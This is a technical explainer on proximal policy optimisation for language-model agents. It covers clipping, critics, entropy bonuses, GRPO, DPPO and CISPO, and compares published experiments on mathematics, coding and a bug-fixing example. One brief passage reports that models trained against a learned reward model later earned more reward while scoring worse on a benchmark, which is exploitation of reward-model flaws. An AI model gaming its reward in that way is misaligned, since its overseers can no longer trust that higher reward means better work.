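# Proximal policy optimisation for language-model agents: clipping, entropy bonuses and exploration

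## What PPO is and how it trains a language-model agent

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the outcome, and an optimiser makes the actions that led to good outcomes more probable. Schulman et al. (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Developers now use PPO or a close variant to train language models as agents, which call tools and read the results over many steps until they finish a job.

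PPO has three parts. Clipping is meant to stop one batch of experience from changing the model too much. A value loss trains a second predictor, which helps determine which actions deserve credit. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over several actions. All three come from problems in which an action was a joint torque or a joystick press. A coding agent instead picks one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand, and it may do so tens of thousands of times before it receives a score. It is not obvious that the three parts still work in this setting.

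### A bug to fix

Suppose a coding agent gets a repository and a bug report. It works in turns, each consisting of one model response, usually with a tool call, and the environment's reply, such as the contents of a file, a compiler error or a test log. The agent takes 40 turns and writes 500 tokens in each, or 20,000 in all. It edits files by exact search-and-replace, so it must reproduce the passage it wants to change character for character and supply the new text. If it gets even one space wrong in the original passage, the edit fails. At the end, a test suite runs, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

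These numbers are typical. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains software-engineering agents with a 64,000-token context and up to 100 tool interactions per attempt. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trains command-line agents that took 26 to 30 turns on average, with hidden tests deciding the reward at the end.

The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. For PPO on a language model, an action is normally a single token, and the state is everything in the context before that token, including the bug report, the agent's earlier output and the tool replies so far. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses this setup for single answers, and Wei and colleagues use it for agents. A trajectory is one full attempt, with everything the agent read and wrote and the reward it earned.

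A whole turn can also count as an action. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability of a turn as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on everything before it. The token-level and turn-level descriptions therefore define the same policy, but they differ in how they assign credit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the turn-level description. It treats a chatbot's answer as one action in a one-step problem, whereas an agent takes many steps in a world it sees only in part. This partial view matters for the bug, because files the agent has not opened are missing from its context, and it has to use some of its 40 turns to gather information.

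A sparse reward is one that comes rarely, typically once at the end. Here the reward is 0 for each of the first 19,999 tokens and either 0 or 1 for the last.

### The training loop

PPO alternates between gathering data and learning from them. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, and a scorer gives each trajectory a reward. The trainer then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average from the same state. It takes several gradient steps on the same batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the others. It then discards the batch and repeats the process with the updated policy.

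PPO was designed to take several gradient steps on the same data. Earlier plain policy-gradient methods took one step per batch, which wastes experience that takes a lot of effort to collect. But reusing data is risky because the advantages describe what happened when the old policy acted, so they become less informative as the new policy moves away from it. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps without a safeguard often produce "destructively large policy updates". The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the old data to remain reliable. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), enforced it with an explicit constraint on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. That required computationally demanding second-order calculations, and PPO was an attempt to get similar protection with ordinary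 gradient steps.

The amount of reuse varies widely. In the Atari runs, eight copies of a game each supplied 128 steps, and PPO went over those 1,024 steps three times in minibatches of 256, making 12 gradient steps per batch. The robotics runs made ten passes over each batch. Language-model training reuses data far less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a single update per batch.

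Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first step on a fresh batch is identical to an unclipped step, because the new and old policies are still the same. If training takes only one step per batch, the clip therefore never acts. It tends to matter again in agent training, even without reuse of batches, because trajectories take so long to collect that many systems collect them while training continues. The old and new policies can then differ before the first step. Wei and colleagues, for example, accepted data from policies up to four versions old in their agent runs.

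### The objective

Write ρₜ for the probability ratio of the action at step t: its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. If the agent wrote a token that had probability 0.20 at the time, and some gradient steps later it has probability 0.24, then ρₜ is 1.2. With Âₜ for the estimated advantage, the clipped term is

L_clip = min( ρₜ · Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

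and the full 2017 objective, which the optimiser maximises on average over all steps in the batch, is

L = L_clip − c₁ · (V(sₜ) − V_target)² + c₂ · S(sₜ)

The clipped term is the part that improves the policy. The interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε is the clip range, and beyond it PPO stops rewarding further movement of the ratio in the favoured direction. With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and its probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.24, this batch gives no incentive to raise it further. Clipping does not pull the probability back either, so the ratio can still end up outside the range.

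The middle term trains the critic, a learned value function V that predicts the reward still to come from a given state. The loss is the squared error between V and V_target, an estimate of that reward computed from the batch. The formula combines the value loss with the clipped objective because the policy and the critic may share a network, in which case one optimiser trains both and c₁ sets the balance between them. If they are separate networks, c₁ is irrelevant.

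The last term is the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's distribution over next actions is. Its formula is S = −Σ p · ln p, summed over all possible actions, and its unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 11.5 when a hundred thousand are. PPO adopted the bonus from earlier work, notably *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which found that it improved exploration by keeping the policy from converging too early on poor deterministic behaviour.

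An agent trained with PPO faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Always taking the action that has worked best so far gives the most reward in the short term, but the agent must sometimes try other actions to find a better one. Suppose a coding agent has learned always to patch the function named in the error message, because that often works. PPO learns only from actions the policy samples, so further training will never teach this agent to fix a bug whose cause lies two files away.

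### Estimating advantages

No one can observe an advantage directly. Rerunning the agent a thousand times from every one of 20,000 tokens would give a good estimate and would cost a fortune. PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. It builds the advantage from the critic's prediction errors:

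δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. The error δₜ is positive when the expected outcome is better after the action than before it, so a good critic can provide feedback throughout the episode even if the only reward comes at the end. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 just before the agent finishes a command that opens a file, and 0.5 once the file's contents are in the context and show the fault. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the token that completed the command gets δ = +0.2. After the last token there is no future reward to predict, so if the critic predicted 0.9 just before it and the tests fail, earning a reward of 0, that token gets δ = −0.9.

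The parameter λ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions. At λ = 0, an action's advantage is just its own δ, which has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted reward that followed minus V(sₜ). For a successful bug fix with γ = 1, that is 1 − V(sₜ). This estimate is free of the critic's bias but noisy, because it depends on chance in everything that happened afterwards.

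A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive late, which biases the estimate even when the critic is perfect. The 2015 paper treats bias as worse than noise, because more data can average out noise but may not stop a biased method from getting stuck on a poor solution.

The 2017 robotics and Atari runs used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99, a reward more than a few hundred actions away has almost no weight. When each action is a token, a single turn of the bug fix takes more actions than that, so with these defaults the final test result would have almost no effect on how the early turns are trained.

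### The original ablation

The main experimental evidence for the clip is a comparison in the PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million steps per run. They averaged the 21 runs into a score on which a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without a clip or a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy, the score was −0.39. With the clip, it was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best score with a KL penalty instead of the clip was 0.74, from a version that adjusts the penalty automatically.

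The gap between −0.39 and the other scores is the most reliable result, but that average is negative because of one task, a running two-legged "half cheetah", on which the policy ended up far worse than random. The comparison searched over ε and the penalty settings but held the rest fixed, including ten passes over each batch. An unclipped method with fewer passes or a smaller step size might have done much better. The clip's lead over the penalty, 0.82 against 0.74 on three seeds, is modest. The experiment therefore supports limiting the update in some way when data are heavily reused, but gives fairly weak support for clipping in particular.

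Engstrom and colleagues later examined the standard PPO code and found nine details that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, initialising the networks in a special way and lowering the learning rate over time. These details, rather than the choice of update, accounted for most of PPO's gain over TRPO. The largest ratios also regularly exceeded 1 + ε during training. These findings are a reason not to credit clipping with everything a PPO run achieves. They are consistent with the 2017 table, which compared clipping with no clipping in one code base.

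The ablation also had no entropy bonus, and the policy and critic were separate networks, so c₁ was not needed. It therefore tested only the first term of the objective. The Atari runs used the full formula, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01, but the paper gives no Atari results without the bonus for comparison. PPO adopted the entropy bonus on the basis of earlier work.

### When the policy is a language model

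The formulas can stay the same when the policy is a language model, but their inputs change. The action set becomes the model's vocabulary. An Atari game offers at most 18 actions, most of them harmless at any given moment. A language model chooses among about a hundred thousand tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense at a given point in a sentence or program.

PPO does not treat tool calls as a separate class of action, although Zhang and colleagues distinguish text from actions that query tools or alter the world, which is sensible for thinking about agents. The ratio, the clip and the entropy bonus apply to a token in a shell command exactly as they do to a token of reasoning. This is awkward in the bug fix, because the bonus rewards variety at the same rate throughout. Variety is useful when the agent decides which file to open, but it breaks the edit when the agent is copying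 out the passage it wants to replace, because only one next token is right.

The recipe for applying PPO to a language model goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. The task there was a single response to a customer's prompt. The reward came from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between answers, and the critic started out as a copy of it. The recipe also added a penalty on every token for moving away from a reference model, namely the supervised model from which training began. The reward at each step is then

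rₜ = (task reward, on the last token only) − β · ln( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) )

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used β = 0.05, and a smaller 0.0325 with its largest reward models.

Both this penalty and the clip compare the model's probabilities with those of another policy. The clip uses the policy that produced the current batch, which is replaced at every iteration, so the model can still move any distance over many small steps. The penalty uses a reference model that usually stays fixed, so it discourages drift over the whole of training. InstructGPT needed the penalty because a reward model is fallible, and a policy optimised hard against it drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. Passing tests are harder to fake, though not impossible, which weakens the case for a penalty. Some researchers keep it and others omit it. The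 objective that Wei and colleagues used for their terminal agents has no such term.

Unlike a single answer, an agent's trajectory includes text returned by tools. By the end of the bug fix, the context holds file contents and test logs as well as the agent's 20,000 tokens, all in one sequence. Trainers mask the tool output, giving it zero weight in the loss, because tokens the model did not choose do not contribute to the policy gradient. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens it wrote and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to the model's weights removes the environment's terms because they do not depend on those weights.

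If tool output is not masked out of the loss, training pushes the model to predict it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which studies agents that query databases, describes this as rewarding the model for memorising the returned rows. Masked output stays in the context, so the model can still use it in later turns.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the mask by training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO to answer questions using a search engine, with and without masking the retrieved passages. The masked version was more accurate on all seven question sets, averaging 0.431 against 0.343 without the mask. This result covers only one model and one kind of tool, but the derivation also supports masking, so there is little reason to doubt that it helps with test logs. *FC-SWE* also masks the record of a failed patch when it copies that record into the prompt for a second try.

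### GRPO, the variant without a critic

Much of the recent evidence comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but drops the critic, because a critic is typically another model about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the bug pass, every token in the passing attempts gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in the failing ones gets about −0.58, whether or not the turn it belongs to was useful. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Because the clipped term is the same formula, an experiment that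 widens or narrows the clip range under GRPO also provides some evidence about PPO's clip, though advantages that are constant along a trajectory may send different tokens to the edge of the range. Such an experiment provides no evidence about the critic, the value loss or GAE, because GRPO has none of them.

According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, and strong results with critics have only recently revived interest. Their own comparison, over more than 1,200 training runs, found that neither training with a critic nor training without one was better in every setting, and that the critic helped most when batches were small. There is therefore plenty of evidence on clipping, mostly from GRPO, but the evidence on critics for long agent tasks is newer and more limited.

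### Kinds of evidence

There are four kinds of evidence about how the parts of PPO behave in an agent. Derivations are exact, but only under assumptions that real training may break. Controlled experiments on single answers, mostly to mathematics problems, change one setting at a time and need little enough compute to repeat, but they involve only one turn and no tool replies. Controlled experiments on multi-turn agents are closer to tasks such as fixing a bug, but there are fewer of them, and some use a single training seed per setting, as in the terminal-agent runs of Wei and colleagues. Training reports from coding agents describe full-scale runs that usually combine many changes, so they are better evidence that the combination worked than of which change was responsible.

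## Theory of the clip: what it limits when there are many possible tokens

For a single token, PPO's clipped term depends on only two numbers, the advantage and the probability ratio. This makes the clip the easiest part of PPO to analyse exactly, and makes it easier to see what changes when the number of possible actions grows from 18 joystick moves to a hundred thousand tokens.

### The four cases

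With ε = 0.2, the clip range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The clipped term is the smaller of ρ·Â and the same product with ρ clipped to this range.

| Advantage | Ratio | ρ·Â | Product with ρ held in range | Clipped term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |
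| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

In the first and last rows, the clipped term is a constant, so the gradient is zero. Both tokens' probabilities have already moved a long way in the direction their advantages favour. In the two middle rows, the token's probability has moved the wrong way, which can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one also changes the probabilities of others. PPO keeps the gradient there, and it pushes the probability back. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a test of distance (has the ratio left the range?) and a test of direction (would this update take it further out?). PPO removes a token's gradient only when the answer to both is yes.

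If a token keeps its gradient, the ratio also scales that gradient. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) proves that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a log-likelihood objective that weights each token by ρ·Â if it keeps its gradient and by 0 if it doesn't. The weight can't exceed 1.2 when the advantage is 1, but its size has no limit when the advantage is negative. Suppose a token had probability 0.001 when the agent wrote it and has 0.05 now, and the attempt failed. Its ratio is 50, so training pushes it down 50 times as hard as a token whose probability hasn't changed, and a few such tokens can dominate a minibatch.

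The "dual clip" adds a second bound when the advantage is negative. The objective becomes max(L_clip, c·Â) for some constant c above 1. With c = 3 and an advantage of −1, the objective stops falling at −3, so a token with a ratio above 3 gets no gradient. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets the upper bound at 10 and cites a 2020 paper on multiplayer battle games for the technique. The dual clip drops tokens from bad attempts that have become more probable anyway, which one would want to correct. Capping the weight at c while keeping the gradient avoids this problem.

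### When the clip acts

The ratio is 1 at the first update on fresh data, so the clip usually acts only when a trainer goes over the same batch several times or splits it into minibatches and takes one step on each. Cai and colleagues collect 1,024 attempts and take eight steps, so the clip can act on the last seven. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training library verl splits batches into minibatches and the library TRL does not, so the same recipe may clip tokens in one library and none in the other without the user noticing.

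Stale data and numerical mismatch can also move the ratio. Most systems generate text with a fast sampling engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Even with identical weights, the two engines round numbers and implement some operations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The ratio between the engines' probabilities varied widely for rare tokens, while the distance between their distributions stayed fairly stable. Such a mismatch can make PPO clip a token before training has changed the weights.

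A trainer can hide the mismatch by recomputing the old policy's probabilities in the training engine, so that the ratio again starts at exactly 1. But the sampling engine chose the tokens, so the recomputed probabilities aren't quite the ones used to sample them. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) includes a baseline that uses one weight to correct for the mismatch and a separate PPO clip to limit movement away from a regularly refreshed copy of the model.

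### One sample of a distance

The trust region is a set of distributions, whereas the clip looks at the probability of one token. Qi and colleagues work out how the two are related. Write μ for the policy that produced the data and π for the updated policy. The total variation distance between their next-token distributions is

D = ½ · Σ |π(a) − μ(a)|

summed over all tokens a in the vocabulary. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no token in common. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a) gives

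D = ½ · Σ μ(a) · |π(a)/μ(a) − 1| = ½ · E[ |ρ − 1| ]

where the expectation is over tokens drawn from μ. The distance is therefore half the expected value of |ρ − 1|. PPO tests |ρ − 1| against ε for the single token it happened to sample, which amounts to estimating an average over a hundred thousand tokens from one draw.

A one-sample estimate of total variation distance is correct on average but can be far off for a single token. In Qi and colleagues' example, a rare token rises from probability 0.0001 to 0.01 and a common one falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, so PPO clips it if its advantage is positive, although its probability has changed by less than 0.01. The common token's ratio is 0.808, just inside the clip range, so PPO does not clip it, although its probability has fallen by 0.19. The rare token gives an estimate of 49.5, although total variation distance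 cannot exceed 1, and the average is still correct only because μ almost never draws that token.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, show that the variance of |ρ − 1| contains a factor of 1/μ(a), so it can grow without limit as tokens get rarer. Together, tokens with probability 0.01 or less made up 7.8 per cent of everything Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base wrote in their sample. At that rate, an agent that writes 20,000 tokens would produce about 1,560 of them.

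Suppose the coding agent almost always opens the file named in the error message, and gives probability 0.0001 to the first token of the path to the faulty file. If each batch could raise that probability only to the edge of the clip range, it would need 26 batches to reach 0.01. In practice a step can overshoot the range, so it may need fewer. At 0.0001, rare sampling is a bigger obstacle than the clip, because the agent would choose that token only about once in 10,000 visits to the same point. The clip probably matters more for moderately unlikely tokens, which the agent samples often enough to learn from.

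An experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this theory. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and found that the tokens PPO's rule clipped mostly had probabilities below about 0.15. When they removed the clip for tokens with probability below 0.1, the model learned considerably faster. Removing both bounds for these tokens worked better than removing either one alone. They also list the tokens clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model, and argue from words such as "Wait" and "Since" that the clip interferes with reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because the same lists contain "the", "in" and a comma, and a ranking by raw count favours common words whether or not the clip is selective.

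### The two improvement bounds

TRPO, PPO's predecessor, came with a guarantee: if the new policy stays close enough to the old one, expected reward can't fall. The original bound breaks down without a discount factor, because it divides by 1 − γ. Qi and colleagues derive replacements for a trajectory of at most T tokens with one reward R at the end. Let J be a policy's expected reward. They begin with an exact identity:

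J(π) − J(μ) = L′ − Δ

L′ = E[ R · Σ (ρₜ − 1) ]

Δ = E[ R · Σ (ρₜ − 1) · (1 − ρₜ₊₁ · ρₜ₊₂ · … · ρ_T) ]

Both sums are over the tokens the model wrote, and the expectations are over trajectories from μ. The derivation is for single answers, but it also holds for an agent, because the environment's replies have the same probability under both policies and cancel out of the ratios.

Token-by-token training increases L′ by raising the ratios of tokens in rewarded trajectories. Δ is the error from treating each token on its own. The effect of changing one token's probability depends on how the probabilities of later tokens have changed, and those changes multiply. If each of the 500 tokens in one turn of the bug fix has a ratio of 1.01, the whole turn becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 times as probable, but PPO clips none of the tokens. Real ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but a per-token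 clip doesn't ensure that they do, which is one reason some trainers clip the ratio of a whole turn instead.

To bound Δ, Qi and colleagues use the identity for total variation twice. The average of |ρₜ − 1| is twice the distance at token t. The average size of the other factor is twice the distance between the policies' distributions over the whole remaining text, which is at most T − t times the largest per-token distance, D_max. If ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, summing over all tokens gives

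J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′ − 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D_max²

The second bound uses the fact that the distance over the remaining text can't exceed 1 either:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′ − 4ξ · D_sum

where D_sum is the expected sum of the per-token distances along the trajectory.

For the bug fix, with T = 20,000, ξ = 1 and a distance of 0.01 at every token, the first penalty is 2 × 20,000 × 19,999 × 0.0001, or about 80,000. The second is 4 × 20,000 × 0.01 = 800. Both bounds are vacuous, because the agent's success rate can't fall by more than 1.

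The average of |ρₜ − 1| is twice the distance, so L′ is at most 2ξ · D_sum, which is half of the second penalty. The second bound therefore can't prove an improvement at any trajectory length, however small the steps are. It can only limit how much worse the policy gets. The first bound can prove an improvement, but only if D_max is below 1/(T − 1), which is 0.00005 for the bug fix. The thresholds in the experiments below are thousands of times larger.

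Clipping also does not enforce the condition in the first bound. D_max is a maximum over every state the model could be in, whereas clipping only withholds gradients from some sampled tokens, and updates for other tokens can still move the policy. However, a vacuous bound is no reason to expect training to fail. The bound covers the worst case, in which every small shift does harm and all the harm accumulates, and typical updates are far from that case. The bounds give some reason to measure shifts in probability instead of ratios, and to be more careful with longer trajectories. They do not determine whether ε should be 0.1 or 0.3, or predict whether a given run will collapse.

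### DPPO

Qi and colleagues replace the clip with divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which keeps PPO's direction test but changes the distance test. DPPO drops a token if the update would move its ratio further from 1 and the distance between the two policies at that point already exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the full distance at every token takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled token a into one category, which reduces the distance to |π(a) − μ(a)|. Another version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately and performed about the same. Other versions use KL divergence.

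As Yao and colleagues note, the simple version is equivalent to a PPO clip whose ε is δ/μ(a). With δ = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.0001 can reach a ratio of 2,001 before DPPO drops it. But δ/μ(a) is never smaller than δ, so with δ = 0.2 the rule is never stricter than PPO's usual lower bound of 0.8. It wouldn't stop the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the shift is only 0.19. Qi and colleagues used δ = 0.2 in four of their five large experiments with this version. The extra freedom for rare tokens is the likelier explanation for any gain there, since the rule doesn't control falls in common tokens more tightly than PPO does. The KL version, with its threshold of 0.05, does stop the fall, which has a divergence of about 0.18.

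Qi and colleagues first compared methods by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100 per cent accuracy on them. DPPO came close. Training with no clip or mask collapsed, as the gap between the sampling and training engines' probabilities kept growing. Training also collapsed with a PPO-style clip based on recomputed probabilities, and with DPPO when it used recomputed probabilities, which is good evidence for using the sampling engine's own. Skipping the recomputation also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter.

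They then looked for the smallest change that would keep the unmasked method from collapsing. Dropping the tokens in below-average attempts whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more was enough, and these made up at most 0.5 per cent of updates. A looser cut-off of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. This is worrying for coding agents trained with GRPO, which gives every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage. A failed bug fix may contain thousands of correct, near-certain tokens, such as those the agent copied from the file it was editing, and training lowers the probability of all of them.

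The larger experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters. The baselines were GRPO with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.27 and CISPO, a method that keeps the gradients of clipped tokens. Qi and colleagues tracked accuracy on problems from AIME, an American school competition, averaged over 32 answers per problem. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five configurations. GRPO collapsed in one configuration and CISPO in another. The 30-billion-parameter models route tokens through subnetworks, and researchers often stabilise such models by recording the sampling engine's routing and replaying it in training. DPPO performed better without this replay than either baseline did with it.

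DPPO also did better than GRPO with a learned reward model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 started with a length-adjusted win rate of 59.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. At step 150 of training, GRPO had raised it to 77.1 and DPPO to 80.9. Later versions earned more reward but scored worse on the benchmark, so a better trust region didn't prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

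DPPO learned faster than the ratio-based clip in the only multi-turn test, an easy Sudoku environment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, but Sudoku doesn't involve searching files or running a test suite. The strongest evidence for DPPO comes from single-turn answers to mathematics problems.

### Changing the threshold or removing the clip

Several papers later in 2026 built on DPPO. Xiangxin Zhou, who co-wrote DPPO, also worked on the three follow-ups from Yao, Mao and their colleagues and from his own group, so these aren't independent confirmations.

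*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies the threshold by position. In the derivation of the first bound, a shift at token t counts in proportion to the number of tokens still to come, so early shifts count more than late ones. The paper's method, CPPO, starts with a threshold of δ and relaxes it gradually to 1.25δ at the last token. It also tightens the threshold for the next token once the average shift so far exceeds a limit. CPPO beat DPPO by 1.9 to 5.6 points across four Qwen3 models, with the largest gain on the largest model, which also had the longest answers. Assigning the same thresholds to random positions worked less well, so the order seems to matter.

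The theory behind CPPO comes no closer to a guarantee, though, because the penalty in its bound is about 360,000 times the maximum reward with 8,000 tokens and the settings for its post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model. A token's position is also a crude guide to its importance in an agent's run. The first file the agent opens affects everything afterwards, but the edit that decides whether the tests pass may come in turn 35.

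Zhou and colleagues correct the direction test instead. Moving one token's ratio back towards 1 also changes the probabilities of all the others, which can increase the distance between the distributions. They derive a formula for the sign of the change in distance. The practical difference is small: the old and new tests disagreed on 82 of the about 1,435 tokens per batch that were outside the trust region. Of the disputed tokens that the old test kept, 36.9 per cent moved further away, compared with 34.2 per cent of those that the new test kept. Their training runs still improved on DPPO.

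A hard cut-off has another weakness, which PPO and DPPO share. Once they drop a token, nothing in its own gradient brings it back. Yao and colleagues replace the cut-off with a penalty:

ρ·Â − (|Â| / 2δ) · μ(a) · (ρ − 1)²

For an update that moves a token away from its old probability, this multiplies the gradient by 1 − |π(a) − μ(a)|/δ. The gradient shrinks as the shift approaches δ and reverses beyond it. DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six settings tested. Without a trust region, the same objective gave mixed results. It did very well in some settings, better than with a hard mask or a ratio-based limit, but its performance dropped during training in three of the six. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. A badly chosen trust region can evidently be worse than none, but training without one is risky.

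Çağatan and colleagues use almost the same penalty but without the factor μ(a), so their clip-free objective still depends on the ratio. It peaks when the ratio is 1 + ε or 1 − ε, where PPO's clip begins. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch about eight times, and at 16 times it collapsed in most configurations. The clip-free version stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. The two methods are equivalent with one update per batch, and the clip-free version's advantage appears only when batches are reused much more than in most language-model training.

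Yao and colleagues got worse results from the same formula, and training often collapsed at low numerical precision. The missing factor may explain the difference. If a rare token has a ratio of 100 and ε is 0.2, the formula multiplies its gradient by −494. Low precision widens the mismatch between engines, which produces more such ratios. They may have been rare with the smaller models in the other study.

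### CISPO: keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

The Chinese company MiniMax took a different route in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its researchers noticed that PPO's rule clipped certain low-probability tokens after the first update on a batch, so those tokens contributed nothing to the remaining updates. Their method, clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), clips the weight on the gradient and keeps the gradient itself. The objective for each token is

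sg( clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ) · Â · ln π(a)

where sg means that the optimiser treats the clipped ratio as a constant. With both bounds at 0.2, the token in the first row of the table above, with advantage +1 and ratio 1.3, gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 0. The failed token with a ratio of 50 also gets 1.2 instead of 50, so CISPO needs no dual clip.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting bias to reduce variance. Clipped weights no longer correct exactly for the difference between the old and new policies, but they keep any one token from dominating the update. Qi and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that CISPO keeps changing a token's probability however far it has already moved, which leaves no trust region. In their small test, CISPO collapsed even sooner than the version with uncapped weights. They suspect that the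 cap mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens, which is the problem CISPO was meant to fix.

Others have had better results with CISPO. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the highest eventual performance of the recent methods. MiniMax kept CISPO for its next models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one intermediate design, a soft gate that gives a token full weight at a ratio of 1 and smoothly reduces that weight as the ratio moves away from 1.

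Two sets of experiments compare these methods. Cai and colleagues, none of whom worked on the DPPO paper, trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on mathematics and on competition programming. Mao and colleagues trained on mathematics only. The table gives average scores in per cent. "Best new variant" is CPPO for Mao and colleagues. For Cai and colleagues, it is a rule that limits the logarithm of the ratio and, like DPPO, gives rare tokens more room to change.

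| Method | Cai: maths, 8B | Cai: code, 8B | Mao: maths, 8B | Mao: maths, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal clip bounds | 27.7 | 52.4 | not tested | not tested |
| GRPO, wider upper bound | 34.6 | 54.3 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Best new variant | 41.5 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CISPO slightly outscored DPPO on Mao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and on both of their 1.7-billion-parameter models, but it collapsed on the largest model. It looks like a reasonable choice that needs monitoring in large models, especially those that route tokens through subnetworks.

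DPPO's gain over the ordinary clip is 11.3 points on mathematics but only 1.4 on code, where simply widening the upper clip bound does slightly better. Cai and colleagues suggest that a program can be correct in many ways, so raising the probability of a few improbable tokens matters less. The established methods differ so little on code that another training run might reorder them, since the scores average eight evaluations of each model, not eight training runs. Competition programming is the closest of these tasks to a coding agent's work, but it still involves a single answer, with no repository to explore and no tool output to read.

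## Theory of entropy: why training narrows a model and what a bonus does

PPO's clip applies to one sampled token at a time, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution over next tokens. Training usually reduces entropy, in many runs nearly to zero. After such an entropy collapse, an agent given eight attempts to fix a bug makes almost the same attempt each time.

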